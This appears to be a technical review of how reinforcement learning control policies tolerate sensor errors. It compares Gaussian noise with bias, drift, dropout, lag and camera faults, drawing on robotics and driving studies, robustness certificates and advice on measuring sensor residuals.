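In *Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning based Obstacle Avoidance for UAVs under Measurement Uncertainty*, Joshi, Kapur and Kandath (2023) tested this on a small drone that had to fly around obstacles to a target. The policy received the distances to the target and to the nearest obstacle, both calculated from a noisy estimate of the drone's position. A flight succeeded if the drone came within 10 cm of the target. The team trained three policies in simulation, with white Gaussian noise of 0, 0.1 and 1 metre, and tested each combination of errors in 1,000 simulated flights.

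| Noise in training | Success with no error | Success with white noise | Success with a constant bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 60% | near 0% at σ = 2 m | falls to 0% at about 0.16 m |
| σ = 0.1 m | about 72% | 76% at σ = 0.5 m, 56% at σ = 3 m | steady up to about 0.11 m, then drops sharply |
| σ = 1 m | near 0% | about 50% at σ = 0.3 m, then a slow decline | near 0% throughout |

A little white noise in training improved tolerance to bias, as the smoothness argument predicts, and also improved performance with perfect readings. The third policy, which was trained with too much noise, learned to fly with errors of about a metre but almost always failed when the readings were perfect.

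Joshi and colleagues also added white noise to readings that already had a bias. With a bias of 0.12 metres, adding noise of 0.1 metres raised the second policy's success rate from 35% to more than 70%. They then tested the approach on a real drone, corrupting its motion-capture position measurements before the policy received them. With a bias of 0.15 metres and no added noise, the first two policies each failed in all five flights. With added noise of σ = 0.8 metres, both succeeded in all five. At σ = 1.3 metres, the first policy failed every time and the second succeeded once.

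Five flights is a small sample, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the added noise had no effect, a split as extreme as five failures in one group and five successes in the other would occur in fewer than 1% of such comparisons. But the flights tested only one bias on a simple course, so they don't show how widely adding noise works.

The added noise may have helped for a reason unrelated to smoothness. With a constant bias alone, the drone flies to the wrong place and stays there. Noise makes it wander, and it only has to enter the target circle once to succeed. Wandering would not help in a task that requires staying on target. On the cart, for instance, adding 1 cm of white noise to a sensor with a 1 cm bias increases the typical error from 1 cm to 1.05 cm.

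*Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* later reported a less encouraging result for a robot hand. Training with Gaussian noise did not protect its syringe policy against the larger constant offsets. These offsets are hard to compare with those in the drone study, because a centimetre matters more to a hand fitting small parts together than to a drone.

### Large errors and lost readings

The smoothness argument applies only near the readings that occurred in training. If the true readings lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has σ = 0.1, the policy almost never trains on a reading beyond 1.6. Nothing in training constrained its response to a faulty sensor that outputs 10.

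A policy that is optimal under Gaussian noise for every possible reading can still respond badly to outliers. Suppose a cart's position varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 cm and the sensor noise has σ = 0.1 cm. The best estimate of the position is then 99% of the reading, however large the reading is. If the sensor outputs 10 cm, the estimate is 9.9 cm. Now suppose the designer assumes that one reading in 100 has an error with σ = 10 cm instead. A reading of 10 cm is almost certainly one of these, and the best estimate falls to 0.1 cm. Ignoring the outlier requires a response that rises for moderate readings and falls again for extreme ones. Neither Gaussian noise nor a penalty on steep responses encourages a policy to learn that shape.

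A reading with Gaussian noise still contains some information about the state. For the cart above, it contains about 3.3 bits, enough to distinguish roughly ten positions. If the sensor fails and outputs only zeros, its readings contain no information about the state, so the policy needs another sensor, a memory of earlier readings or a safe default action. It may never learn to use any of these if the sensor always works in training.

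A smooth policy can still fail when a sensor sticks. If a balancing robot tips over while its sensor is stuck, the reading stays the same, so a policy without memory keeps choosing the same action, however smooth it is. A policy with memory may do no better. If it has learned from white noise that readings which agree with each other are reliable, it will treat the stuck sensor's identical readings as unusually reliable.

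### Does training transfer between kinds of noise?

Early evidence came from image classifiers. Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained on one kind of image distortion could outperform people on it and still do badly on other kinds, even when the two kinds were pixel noise that looked much alike to a person. In 2020, Evgenia Rusak and colleagues reported a more favourable result. Training with Gaussian noise improved accuracy on many other corruptions if they chose the size of the noise well.

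The choice of test corruptions may explain part of the difference. In 2021, Eric Mintun and colleagues found that altering training images helps most against corruptions that resemble the alterations, and that several popular methods did worse on a new set of dissimilar corruptions. All of these experiments use single pictures. A classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't change the next picture, so the results provide little evidence about errors that build up in a feedback loop.

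*Search for Robust Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2020) trained cart-pole policies at four levels of Gaussian noise and tested each policy at all four. The levels were 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 times the natural spread of each reading, measured while the cart moved at random. The following figures come from a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates successful policies. They give the reward as a share of the reward for a policy trained and tested without noise.

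| Noise in the test | Trained at 0 | Trained at 0.25 | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Training at the highest noise level improved the results at every other noise level and did not worsen them when the readings were perfect. By contrast, Glossop and colleagues had found that training with observation noise nearly eliminated the return on a cart-pole. The studies differ in many ways, but one plausible reason for the opposite results is that Li's policies were much easier to train. Each had only four weights, one for each reading, and moved the cart left or right according to the sign of the weighted sum.

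That design also rules out the simplest form of the smoothness explanation. Halving all four weights would not change the sign of the sum, so training can't make the policy gentler by shrinking them. It can only change how much each reading counts relative to the others. Noise training may have given more weight to readings that remained useful under noise.

Every error in Li's study was Gaussian and independent from step to step. The table is therefore evidence that preparing for one amount of noise can protect against other amounts, but not that it protects against other kinds of error.

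### Random and worst-case errors

Gaussian noise on many inputs is milder than it looks, because the separate errors partly cancel. Consider a linear policy with d inputs:

u = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_d y_d

If each input has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the action has an error with standard deviation σ|w|, where |w| = √(w₁² + … + w_d²). Together, the input errors form a vector with a typical length of σ√d. The most harmful error vector of that length makes each input's error proportional to that input's weight, so that every contribution to the action's error has the same sign. The action is then wrong by σ√d|w|, which is √d times the standard deviation under independent errors.

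The worst error is twice as harmful as a typical random one for cart-pole, which has four inputs, about four times as harmful for a simulated robot with 17 inputs, and 84 times as harmful for a picture of 84 by 84 pixels. A tester would have to raise σ to 0.84 for a typical Gaussian error to harm the picture's policy as much as the worst error does at σ = 0.01. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, noise that large would obscure most of the picture.

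The worst sensor error can occur without an attacker. If a controller averages 16 thermometers, the worst error shifts all of them by the same amount, as a shared calibration mistake would. This throws the average off by four times as much as independent errors of the same size.

The factor √d is exact only for linear policies. A neural network may be more sensitive to errors at some observations than at others, and bounds on its actions may reduce the harm. But the calculation explains how a policy can pass a test with random noise and still fail under an error of the same length.

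### Certificates from deliberately added noise

Adding Gaussian noise on purpose can nevertheless provide a guarantee against worst-case errors. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies that add fresh Gaussian noise to every observation before choosing an action, in service as well as in training. An adversary may also alter the observations, and may choose each alteration after seeing everything that has happened so far. It has one budget B for the whole episode:

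√(|ε₁|² + |ε₂|² + … + |ε_T|²) ≤ B

Here |εₜ| is the length of the alteration at step t. If the policy succeeds with probability p without the adversary, it succeeds with the adversary with a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z.

The formula is easiest to understand for a single input at a single step. The added noise has a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and an alteration of B moves the centre to B. When B is small compared with σ, the two distributions overlap so much that the policy often can't distinguish an altered reading from an unaltered one, so its chance of success can't change much. The worst case is a policy that succeeds exactly when the noisy reading falls below some threshold, and the formula gives its success rate after the shift. Kumar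 and colleagues proved that an adversary that spreads its budget over many steps and reacts to events can do no more damage than this. Some combinations of task and policy reach the bound exactly, so improving the guarantee requires assuming more about the task.

For a policy that succeeds in 99% of episodes with its own added noise, the guarantee is:

| Total error B | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|
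| 0 | 99% |
| 1σ | 91% |
| 2σ | 63% |
| 3σ | 25% |

The guarantee covers bias, drift, outliers and lost readings, as long as the total error stays within the budget B. But lasting errors use up the budget quickly. A constant bias b on one input for T steps has a total length of b√T. With B = 1 and 1,000 steps, the largest bias covered is 1/√1,000, or about 0.03.

| Error | Largest size covered by B = 1 |
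|---|---|
| One wrong reading at one step | 1 |
| Constant bias on one input for 1,000 steps | 0.03 |
| The same bias on each of 17 inputs for 1,000 steps | 0.008 |
| The same shift in every pixel of one 84-by-84 picture | 0.012 |

Losing a frame causes an even larger error. If every pixel has a brightness of 0.5 and the camera outputs a black frame instead, the error has a length of 0.5 × 84 = 42, which is 42 times this budget.

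Adding more noise increases the budget, but the policy has to work with that noise. Suppose a designer wants at least 90% success despite a bias of 0.5 on one input for 1,000 steps. The total error is 15.8, so a policy that succeeds 99% of the time under the added noise needs a σ of about 15, thirty times the bias. Few policies could reach 99% under such noise. In attack experiments, *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that a larger σ made policies more robust, but too large a σ lowered the reward.

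Kumar and colleagues got useful guarantees on short tasks. They tested their policies on cart-pole, on a car that has to climb a hill, and on the Atari games Pong and Freeway. For cart-pole and a single round of Pong, which typically lasts about 100 steps, their policies were guaranteed to perform better under any attack within the budget than ordinary policies actually performed under one practical attack. The guarantee did not extend well to a full game of Pong, and they report that it does not scale with the length of the game.

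The smoothed policies also withstood an actual attack much better than the formula guaranteed, though it is unclear whether the formula was too conservative or the attack too weak. A particular control loop may also tolerate a much larger bias than its certificate covers, because the formula has to hold for every possible task, including the most fragile.

### How far can an observation model deviate?

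Designers can get a less pessimistic answer by analysing the actual task. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) start with a finished policy and the largest loss of return its designer would accept, then calculate how wrong the sensor model can be before the loss exceeds that limit.

The sensor model is a POMDP's observation function, Z(o | a, s′). A deviation of size δ may change any of its probabilities by up to δ:

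|Z′(o | a, s′) − Z(o | a, s′)| ≤ δ

Z is the assumed model and Z′ is the real one. For a given δ, the method finds the worst permitted Z′ and calculates the policy's return under it. A larger δ only adds permitted models, so the worst return cannot improve as δ grows. The method can therefore search by repeatedly halving the range of δ. It tries 0.5 first, then 0.75 if the loss is acceptable or 0.25 if it is not. After 24 halvings, the answer is accurate to within one ten-millionth.

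The researchers distinguish two kinds of deviation. A fixed deviation, such as a camera's permanent calibration error, stays the same throughout the run. They call this kind "sticky". A history-dependent deviation may change with earlier actions and observations. Fixed deviations are a special case of history-dependent ones, so a policy can never tolerate more history-dependent deviation than fixed deviation.

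In one of their examples, a rover has to decide whether to cross a patch of sand, which is safe if the grains are large and smooth or small and angular. It measures size first and then texture. Suppose the grains are large and angular, so crossing is unsafe. If the rover has measured the size correctly, mistaking "angular" for "smooth" sends it into the sand. If it has mistaken "large" for "small", the same texture mistake keeps it out. A fixed fault that makes texture mistakes more likely therefore does harm in the first case and helps in the second, while a history-dependent fault can occur in the first case alone. For a 10% loss of return, the policy tolerated a fixed deviation of 0.1078 and a history-dependent one of 0.1006.

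Tolerance varied much more between tasks. In the Tiger problem, an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before choosing which to open. A history-dependent deviation of 0.0031 was enough to reduce its policy's return by 5%. In RockSample, where a rover looks for valuable rocks on a grid, the same loss took a deviation of 0.1413, about 45 times as large. On the same RockSample map, no deviation could reduce the return by more than 35%. A policy can thus be robust to sensor errors partly because much of its return doesn't depend on the sensor.

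Kraske and colleagues compared two policies for inspecting factory parts, one written for a measuring machine with 99% accuracy and the other for a machine with about 90%. Each policy accepted about one faulty part in 100 with the machine it was written for. The policy written for the less accurate machine tolerated considerably more measurement error before it accepted too many faulty parts. In this example, preparing for frequent errors protected against even more frequent ones, although the errors were of the same kind.

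The worst case is easier to compute for history-dependent deviations, even though they are more general, because the method can find it separately for each state of the policy's memory, whereas a fixed deviation must be the same in all of them. For a 7-by-7 RockSample map, the analysis took about six minutes for history-dependent deviations and nearly three and a half hours for fixed ones.

The method needs a finite model of the task and a policy with finite memory. It also assumes that every observation that can occur in reality has a nonzero probability in the assumed model. It would therefore miss the false angles on Qantas flight 72, or an absent reading, unless the designer had listed such observations as possible.

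The size of δ also doesn't directly measure bias or drift. Suppose a sensor has white Gaussian noise and rounds each reading to the nearest multiple of σ. A constant bias of σ changes the probabilities of readings by up to 0.18, so a policy that tolerates a fixed deviation of 0.18 can handle it. Drift requires a much larger allowance. White noise rounds to zero with probability 0.38 at every step. For drift with the same overall spread and a correlation of 0.95 between successive errors, that probability rises to 0.89 whenever the previous error was zero. If the state has barely changed, the previous reading shows this, so the drift counts as a history-dependent deviation of at least 0.5.

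## How do verdicts on robustness change with the kind of error tested?

### Pushing a box

*Nonprehensile Planar Manipulation through Reinforcement Learning with Multimodal Categorical Exploration* (Del Aguila Ferrandis, Moura and Vijayakumar, 2023) provides an unusually clear comparison between white noise and bias. It trains a policy entirely in simulation for a robot that pushes a box across a table. Thirty times a second, the policy receives the position and angle of the box and the position of the pusher, and chooses the pusher's velocity. The policy also has a memory of earlier readings. A test episode succeeds if the box comes to rest within 0.75 cm and 9.7° of its target in at most 30 seconds.

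In training, the team added per-step and per-episode Gaussian noise together, each with σ = 0.1 cm for positions and 0.02 radians (about 1.1°) for the angle. They then tested the finished policy at four levels of each kind of noise, including zero, running 1,000 episodes for each of the 16 combinations. The angle noise grew in proportion to the position noise, up to 0.09 radians (5.2°). The table gives the success rates.

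| Per-episode noise | Per-step noise: none | 0.1 cm | 0.3 cm | 0.45 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 cm | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| 0.3 cm | 95.7% | 97.0% | 97.2% | 96.4% |
| 0.45 cm | 84.5% | 87.5% | 91.3% | 90.6% |

At 0.1 cm, neither per-step nor per-episode noise did measurable harm. At 0.45 cm, four and a half times the training level, the policy still succeeded in 99.0% of episodes under per-step noise, but in only 84.5% under per-episode noise. The average time to reach the target rose from 4.9 seconds to 5.4 seconds under per-step noise and 9.1 seconds under per-episode noise. An experimenter who tested only per-step noise could have wrongly concluded that the policy would work with a much worse tracking system, whatever the source of its errors.

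Much of the loss follows from the size of the target. The policy can use its memory to average out per-step noise, but with a bias it pushes the box to the wrong place, as happened with the cart. Suppose that it always stops when the readings match the target, and that the simulator judges success by the box's true position. The box is then off by exactly the bias. With σ = 0.45 cm along each axis, the share of episodes in which the bias is longer than 0.75 cm is

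exp(−0.75²/(2 × 0.45²)) = 25%

The angle error exceeds 9.7° in 6% of episodes, so about 29% should fail for one reason or the other. For noise of 0.3 cm, the same calculation predicts 5% failures, close to the actual 4.3%. At 0.45 cm, the policy failed in only 15.5% of episodes instead of the predicted 29%. It may have succeeded partly by accident, because an episode counts as a success as soon as the box comes to rest close enough to the target, even if its measured position is elsewhere.

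Such accidents could also explain why, in the bottom row, success rose from 84.5% to 91.3% when the team added per-step noise of 0.3 cm to the bias of 0.45 cm. The difference is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of episodes. Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues suggest that the noise gave the policy more varied observations, some of which triggered useful behaviour. Joshi and colleagues had a similar result with their drone. Per-step noise did almost no harm by itself and helped when there was a large bias, so testing each error separately and adding up the losses would have given the wrong prediction for the combined result.

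All these figures come from one policy, which had trained with both kinds of noise. A policy trained only with per-step noise might tolerate bias less well. The policy succeeded in 97.3% of 75 runs on a physical robot, but its position data came from a motion-capture system whose errors were probably small. These runs are therefore weak evidence that the policy tolerates large biases.

### Worse than no camera

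In *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, the larger constant offsets made the syringe policy that used camera input perform worse than one that received only the hand's joint angles. The paper reports no such result under Gaussian noise.

On the marker task, the camera remained worth having under both kinds of error:

| Condition | Goal-reaching reward |
|---|---|
| Full policy, main comparison | 1,280 |
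| Gaussian noise with σ = 3 cm | 964 |
| Constant offset of 3 cm on top of ordinary Gaussian noise | 671 |
| Joint angles only, no camera | 338 |

The offset reduced the reward by 609 points and the Gaussian noise by 316, but even with the offset, the policy earned twice as much as the one without a camera. A Gaussian test would have led to the right decision about whether to use the camera for the marker, but to the wrong one for the syringe if the camera's calibration was poor enough.

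The offset at which a camera becomes worse than having no camera depends on how well the hand performs without one. On the marker task, the policy without a camera completed the assembly in 11% of 500 episodes, compared with 65% for the full policy, so the camera's readings could get much worse before they stopped helping.

The errors in the two tests differ in size because the offset was added to Gaussian noise. If that noise had the training value of 1 cm and the offset was 3 cm along each axis, the RMS error per axis was √(3² + 1²) = 3.16 cm, only 5% more than in the Gaussian test. If 3 cm was instead the total length of the offset, the combined error was smaller than in the Gaussian test. In either case, the difference in size alone is a poor explanation for nearly double the loss.

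Neither test reproduces the errors that occur when fingers hide a part. To measure those errors, the researchers kept each object still, covered more and more of it, and compared the tracker's estimates with one made in full view. Severe covering could produce large errors or make the tracker lose the object. Most valid estimates differed by less than 1.5 cm, but that figure excludes errors above 2 cm and lost objects, which the paper counts as failures and reports separately.

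The policies worked on a real hand even though all the sensor noise in training was per-step Gaussian noise. In 20 attempts at each task, the hand assembled 15 bottles, 17 syringes and 16 markers. The rest of the system helped by reducing errors that this noise doesn't represent. At the start of each run, the software measured the camera's position from a visual marker fixed to the hand's bracket, which reduces bias. It rejected any estimate that jumped more than 6 cm between frames, which removes many outliers. When an estimate was invalid, it kept the last accepted one for up to 120 frames, so a brief loss of tracking didn't leave the policy without a reading. Per-step Gaussian noise may be a reasonable model of the errors that remain.

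### Which network copes with dropout?

The kind of error can also change which of several policy designs does best. In *When Sensors Fail*, Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026) trained policies for four simulated walking and running robots with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They compared a memoryless network with several kinds that use earlier observations, including recurrent networks, which compress the past into a running summary, and a Transformer, which stores recent observations and can access any of them directly.

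When all the sensors worked, the memoryless network often earned the highest return. A single observation of these robots contains nearly everything a policy needs, so memory adds complexity with little benefit. On the running robot HalfCheetah, however, the Transformer did best. When sensors dropped out, the Transformer had the highest median return on all four robots. The memoryless network lost the most on average, especially on the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. Most recurrent networks did little better, so memory alone was not enough to handle sensor dropout.

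Each network was tested under the same conditions it was trained in, with eight training runs and 100 test episodes. The results therefore show which design to choose when dropout is expected, but not how a policy trained with perfect sensors would perform when dropout first occurs.

The dropout comes from a model with two layers. Each sensor has its own on-off state, and each of three groups of sensors has another, which represents a shared part such as a power line. A sensor delivers a reading only if both are on:

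xᵢ(t) = zᵢ(t) · yⱼ(t)

Here zᵢ is 1 if sensor i is working and 0 if it has failed, and yⱼ does the same for its group j. At each step, a working sensor fails with probability 1% and a failed one recovers with probability 90%. For groups, the probabilities are 55% and 90%. The share of time that a sensor delivers readings is therefore

0.9/(0.01 + 0.9) × 0.9/(0.55 + 0.9) = 0.989 × 0.621 = 61%

The group layer makes readings drop out together. If the three groups fail independently of each other, all of them are off in about one step in 18, and the policy receives no readings. If HalfCheetah's 17 readings instead dropped out independently, each for the same share of the time, all 17 would be missing in only about one step in ten million.

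These settings produce very short outages, although the model could also produce long ones. A failed group has a 90% chance of recovering at each step, so its outages last about 1.1 steps on average (1/0.9), and only one in 100 lasts three steps or more. In HalfCheetah, where a step lasts 0.05 seconds, the average outage lasts about 0.06 seconds.

These outages are shorter than they would be if each step were drawn independently. A group is off 38% of the time, but if it is off at one step, the chance that it is off at the next is only 10%. With an independent 38% chance at every step, the average outage would last 1.6 steps. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues call the failures temporally persistent and use "Sensor Drift" in their title, but the experiment tests neither long outages nor drift in the engineering sense.

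This matters for the Transformer's advantage. When a group is off, there is a 90% chance that its readings were available one step earlier, and a network that can look back can retrieve them. A memoryless network given the last available reading instead of a zero might have done nearly as well, but the comparison doesn't include one. Dividing both group probabilities by 100, to 0.55% and 0.9%, would leave sensors working for about the same share of the time but lengthen the average outage to 111 steps. A recent reading would then usually be missing too, and the policy would have to work out the state from other sensors or act cautiously, which might change the ranking.

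The policies also had help that a real failure may not provide. Each failed input was set to zero, and an extra signal identified which inputs had failed. Without that signal, a policy reading zero from a broken wire would have to distinguish the fault from a correct reading of zero.

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the average loss of return:

average loss ≤ (L_Q L_π/(1 − γ)) · Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) hᵢ

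In this formula, L_π is the maximum rate at which the policy's actions change with its readings, and L_Q is the maximum rate at which future reward changes with the action. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, hᵢ is the average absolute value of reading i, and pᵢ is the share of time that sensor i works. The limit grows when sensors are off for more of the time and when the policy responds more steeply to its readings.

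The limit on the average doesn't depend on how long each outage lasts, so outages of 1.1 steps and of 111 steps give the same limit if sensors are off for the same share of the time. A second part of the theorem, which covers variation around the average, does grow with the length of outages. Systems with the same limit on the average can still lose different amounts. The balancing robot described earlier can recover from four wrong readings spread over 100 steps but falls after four in a row.

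The study didn't test Gaussian noise. It shows that the best design with perfect sensors often isn't the best with dropout, but it doesn't show whether the Transformer would also have performed best with Gaussian noise. It might have, because past observations also help a policy average out white noise.

### Moved cameras and shifted maps

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 simulated tasks in which an experimenter can disturb the policy's observations, actions or rewards, or the physics of the simulation. The disturbances can be random or chosen by an adversary, can be combined, and can occur at every step or only occasionally. The experimenter can introduce them during training or only in the test. Gu and colleagues found significant weaknesses in each of the standard and robust algorithms they tested.

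Wibowo and colleagues used results from this benchmark and from RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark by Yuan and colleagues for policies that learn from images. One set of RL-ViGen tasks, called Adroit, involves a simulated robot hand. Six methods learned the tasks with one camera position and one set of colours, then faced changed colours or a moved camera without further training. These are some of their success rates:

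| Method | Large colour change | Small camera change | Large camera change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 60% | 71% | 16% |
| SRM | 37% | 61% | 13% |
| SGQN | 32% | 73% | 51% |
| SVEA | 23% | 42% | 9.9% |
| CURL | 0.6% | 61% | 23% |
| VRL3 | 0% | 61% | 22% |

PIE-G did best after the large colour change but came fourth after the large camera change. CURL and VRL3 almost never succeeded with new colours, yet both beat PIE-G after the large camera change. An engineer who chose PIE-G for its tolerance of new colours would therefore have made a poor choice for a robot whose camera gets knocked.

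A moved camera resembles a bias because the error lasts for the whole episode, but unlike a constant offset, the error in an object's apparent position depends on where the object is. Random noise in each pixel reproduces neither property. These tests did not include Gaussian noise, so we can't tell from them how well a Gaussian test would have predicted the ranking. "Small" and "large" here mean the benchmark's easy and hard settings, which have no common scale across colours and cameras.

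Wibowo and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which an agent on a 30-by-30 grid saw the cells around it and had to reach a goal while avoiding ten obstacles. After 250 episodes, they changed one part of the task and let the agent keep learning for another 150. In one version, they shifted the agent's view by one cell in both directions, so obstacles appeared next to their true positions. Cells that left the view on one side reappeared on the other, so the view lost no information and a learner could in principle recover completely.

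The shifted view caused only a small decline in success for PPO, but sharp drops followed by partial recovery for two other standard algorithms, DQN and A2C. DQN's average success rate over all 400 episodes was 0.479 with the shift and 0.687 without it. The two conditions differed only in the last 150 episodes, so DQN's average success rate in those episodes was about 55 percentage points lower with the shift.

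The order changed when the obstacles began to move. DQN recovered almost completely, while PPO was harmed more than by any other change. The experiment shows that an algorithm that copes with one change may not cope with others, but five runs per condition on one simple task can't establish a general ranking. The experiment also measures relearning, which a policy with fixed weights can't do once deployed.

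### Driving with damaged images

For camera-based policies, experimenters have compared Gaussian noise directly with other faults. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) tested driving agents in CARLA, a city traffic simulator. The agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what they will observe next. The researchers trained one agent normally and another on images with added Gaussian noise. A third agent, of their own design, compares its observations with the world model's predictions and ignores the sensors that make the mismatch, or surprise, unusually large.

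The tests damaged up to five sensors at once and always left at least one intact. Gaussian noise changed individual pixels at random, glare turned the whole image white, jitter changed its brightness or contrast at random, and lag repeated old images for several steps. The agents received no warning of any fault.

| Agent | Gaussian noise | Other faults |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | Steepest decline | Steepest decline |
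| Trained with Gaussian noise | More stable at moderate levels, worse as failures intensified | Also worse as failures intensified |
| Ignores surprising sensors | Similar to the agent trained with Gaussian noise | Clearest advantage under glare and jitter, some decline under lag |

A Gaussian test would have shown that the normally trained agent was the weakest, but it would have been less useful for choosing between the other two. On a task with a stop sign, the agent that ignores surprising sensors roughly matched the agent trained with Gaussian noise, although it had never trained on that noise. Its advantage was clearest under glare and jitter, where damaged images severely misled the other agents.

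This comparison is weak evidence about whether Gaussian training can ever protect against glare, because the agents differ in more than their training noise. One of them can switch sensors off and was trained to drive with some of them missing. That ability is especially useful when at least one sensor is always intact. If a fault damaged every camera in the same way, the agent would have no good sensor left to choose.

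In another experiment, the researchers gave the agent a single image at each step and varied both the strength of the damage and the share of images damaged. Damaging more images generally did more harm than damaging each one more severely. This is plausible for an agent with a world model, which can rely on its own predictions for a few steps but gradually loses track of the traffic. However, the result depends on the chosen levels of damage, since there is no natural way to equate an amount of extra glare with damage to another tenth of the images.

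Jiang's robot arm coped well with a single outdated image, but lag was more harmful in CARLA, where performance on all three driving tasks fell almost steadily as the lag became more severe. The CARLA agents received old images for several steps in a row, and traffic keeps moving during that time. If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, an image that is half a second old shows it 5 metres, about a car's length, from its true position.

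The researchers also tested the surprise method on Cosmos, a large model that generates video. They damaged 75% of the input images and scored the quality of the video Cosmos produced without the method. The score was 0.767 for Gaussian noise, 0.726 for glare, 0.719 for jitter and 0.787 for partly covered images. At these settings, Gaussian noise ranked between the mildest and the most harmful kinds of damage. Cosmos controlled nothing in this test, so the scores don't measure how well a robot would act on its predictions.

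### What does "the same size" mean?

In the box-pushing experiment, the team used noise with σ = 0.45 cm both when redrawing it at each step and when holding it for an episode. That is the right comparison for someone who knows only how far a typical reading is from the truth, but it is also reasonable to match the errors after averaging. If the policy could perfectly average ten successive readings, which span a third of a second, per-step noise of 0.45 cm would shrink to 0.45/√10 = 0.14 cm, while a bias would stay the same. The fair match would then be a bias of 0.14 cm. In the table, biases of 0.1 and 0.3 cm left success at 99.0% and 95.7%, so a bias of 0.14 cm would probably have done little harm. Matching the errors after averaging would therefore have removed most of the difference.

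Both comparisons are correct, but they measure different things. Matching single readings shows the effect of errors persisting. Matching averaged readings removes that effect, so any remaining difference must have another cause, such as the way a biased policy approaches the target.

Even two biases with the same RMS size can lead to different verdicts. Suppose again that the box always ends up off target by exactly the bias. A fixed offset of 0.45 cm in each direction has a total length of 0.64 cm, which is within the tolerance of 0.75 cm, so every episode succeeds. If the experimenter instead draws the offset in each direction from a Gaussian with σ = 0.45 cm, a quarter of the episodes fail because their total offset exceeds the tolerance. Raising the fixed offset to 0.55 cm makes every episode fail. A test with a single fixed offset may therefore show either perfect robustness or none,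 depending on whether its total length exceeds the tolerance.

Units cause further trouble when the errors affect different parts of the loop. Wibowo and colleagues give results from Gu and colleagues for a PPO policy on HalfCheetah that had trained without noise:

| Gaussian noise in the test | Return with noise on observations | Return with noise on actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,751 | 5,751 |
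| σ = 0.10 | 901 | 3,790 |
| σ = 0.15 | 616 | 3,072 |

The table is good evidence that this policy needs accurate readings. The policy seems far more sensitive to errors in its observations than in its actions, but the table is poor evidence that observation errors are worse in general. Wibowo and colleagues warn that noise with the same standard deviation may not be equally strong in observations and actions. HalfCheetah's actions run from −1 to 1, so a σ of 0.1 is a twentieth of their range. If the noise applies to the raw readings, the same σ is 5.7° for a joint angle, but only 1% of a joint speed of 10 radians per second. Observation noise also affects 17 readings, while action noise affects only six actions.

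The same table shows how a large error can hide differences. Raising σ from 0.10 to 0.15 lowered the return by 718 points for noise on actions but only 285 for noise on observations. Observation noise at σ = 0.10 had already removed 84% of the return, so the smaller drop doesn't show that the policy is less sensitive to the amount of observation noise. Small errors can hide differences too. In the Adroit tests, SGQN and PIE-G were almost level after the small camera change, at 73% and 71%, but 35 percentage points apart after the large one. An experimenter needs results at several error sizes, including some at which policies succeed only some of the time.

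Dropout is harder to match with a Gaussian test because a lost reading has no σ. In the PPO study, the software rescaled each reading to have a standard deviation of about 1, then replaced lost readings with zero. The error from a lost reading is therefore as large as the reading itself. Since 39% of readings were missing, the overall RMS error is about √0.39 = 0.62. A Gaussian test with σ = 0.62 would have the same RMS error, but it would spread the error over every reading, while dropout leaves 61% of them unchanged. The extra signal that marks missing readings makes dropout easier still. That signal might be the reason if the Gaussian test proved harder, so a fair comparison would need a dropout test without it.

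For a particular machine, it may be most useful to compare random errors and biases of different sizes, because the two have different causes. Suppose a tracking system for the box-pushing robot has random errors of 0.3 cm, and an installer can typically align it to within 0.1 cm. The policy then succeeds in 99.0% of episodes, and bias is a minor concern. If a more precise camera reduces the random errors to 0.1 cm, but someone knocks its mounting and the typical offset grows to 0.45 cm, success falls to 87.5%.

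## What can replace or supplement Gaussian noise, and at what cost?

The best replacement for white Gaussian noise depends on a particular sensor's errors, so an engineer should measure them first. The usual method is to run the machine normally while a more accurate instrument, such as a motion-capture system, records the same quantity. Subtracting this reference from the sensor's reading at each step gives a log of errors, called residuals.

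### Checking the residuals

The mean of the log shows the sensor's bias. If every run has the same mean, the engineer can subtract it from future readings instead of modeling it as noise. If the mean changes from run to run, for instance because someone remounts the camera each morning, the simulator should draw a new offset for each episode. Longer runs don't improve the estimate of how much those offsets vary, because each mounting provides only one example. With ten mountings, the estimated standard deviation has a standard error of about 24%.

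To check for drift, the engineer subtracts the mean error and calculates the correlation between each error and the error k steps later. For 1,000 readings of white noise, this correlation lies between −0.06 and 0.06 about 95% of the time.

Drift also makes the mean harder to measure. If errors k steps apart have a correlation of ρᵏ, then n readings determine the mean about as well as

n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

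independent ones. With n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.95, that is only 26. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 cm, the mean has a standard error of 0.20 cm, whereas 1,000 independent readings would give 0.03 cm. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore take an ordinary mean of 0.2 cm for overwhelming evidence of a bias. Reaching 0.03 cm takes about 39,000 readings, or six and a half minutes at 100 readings a second.

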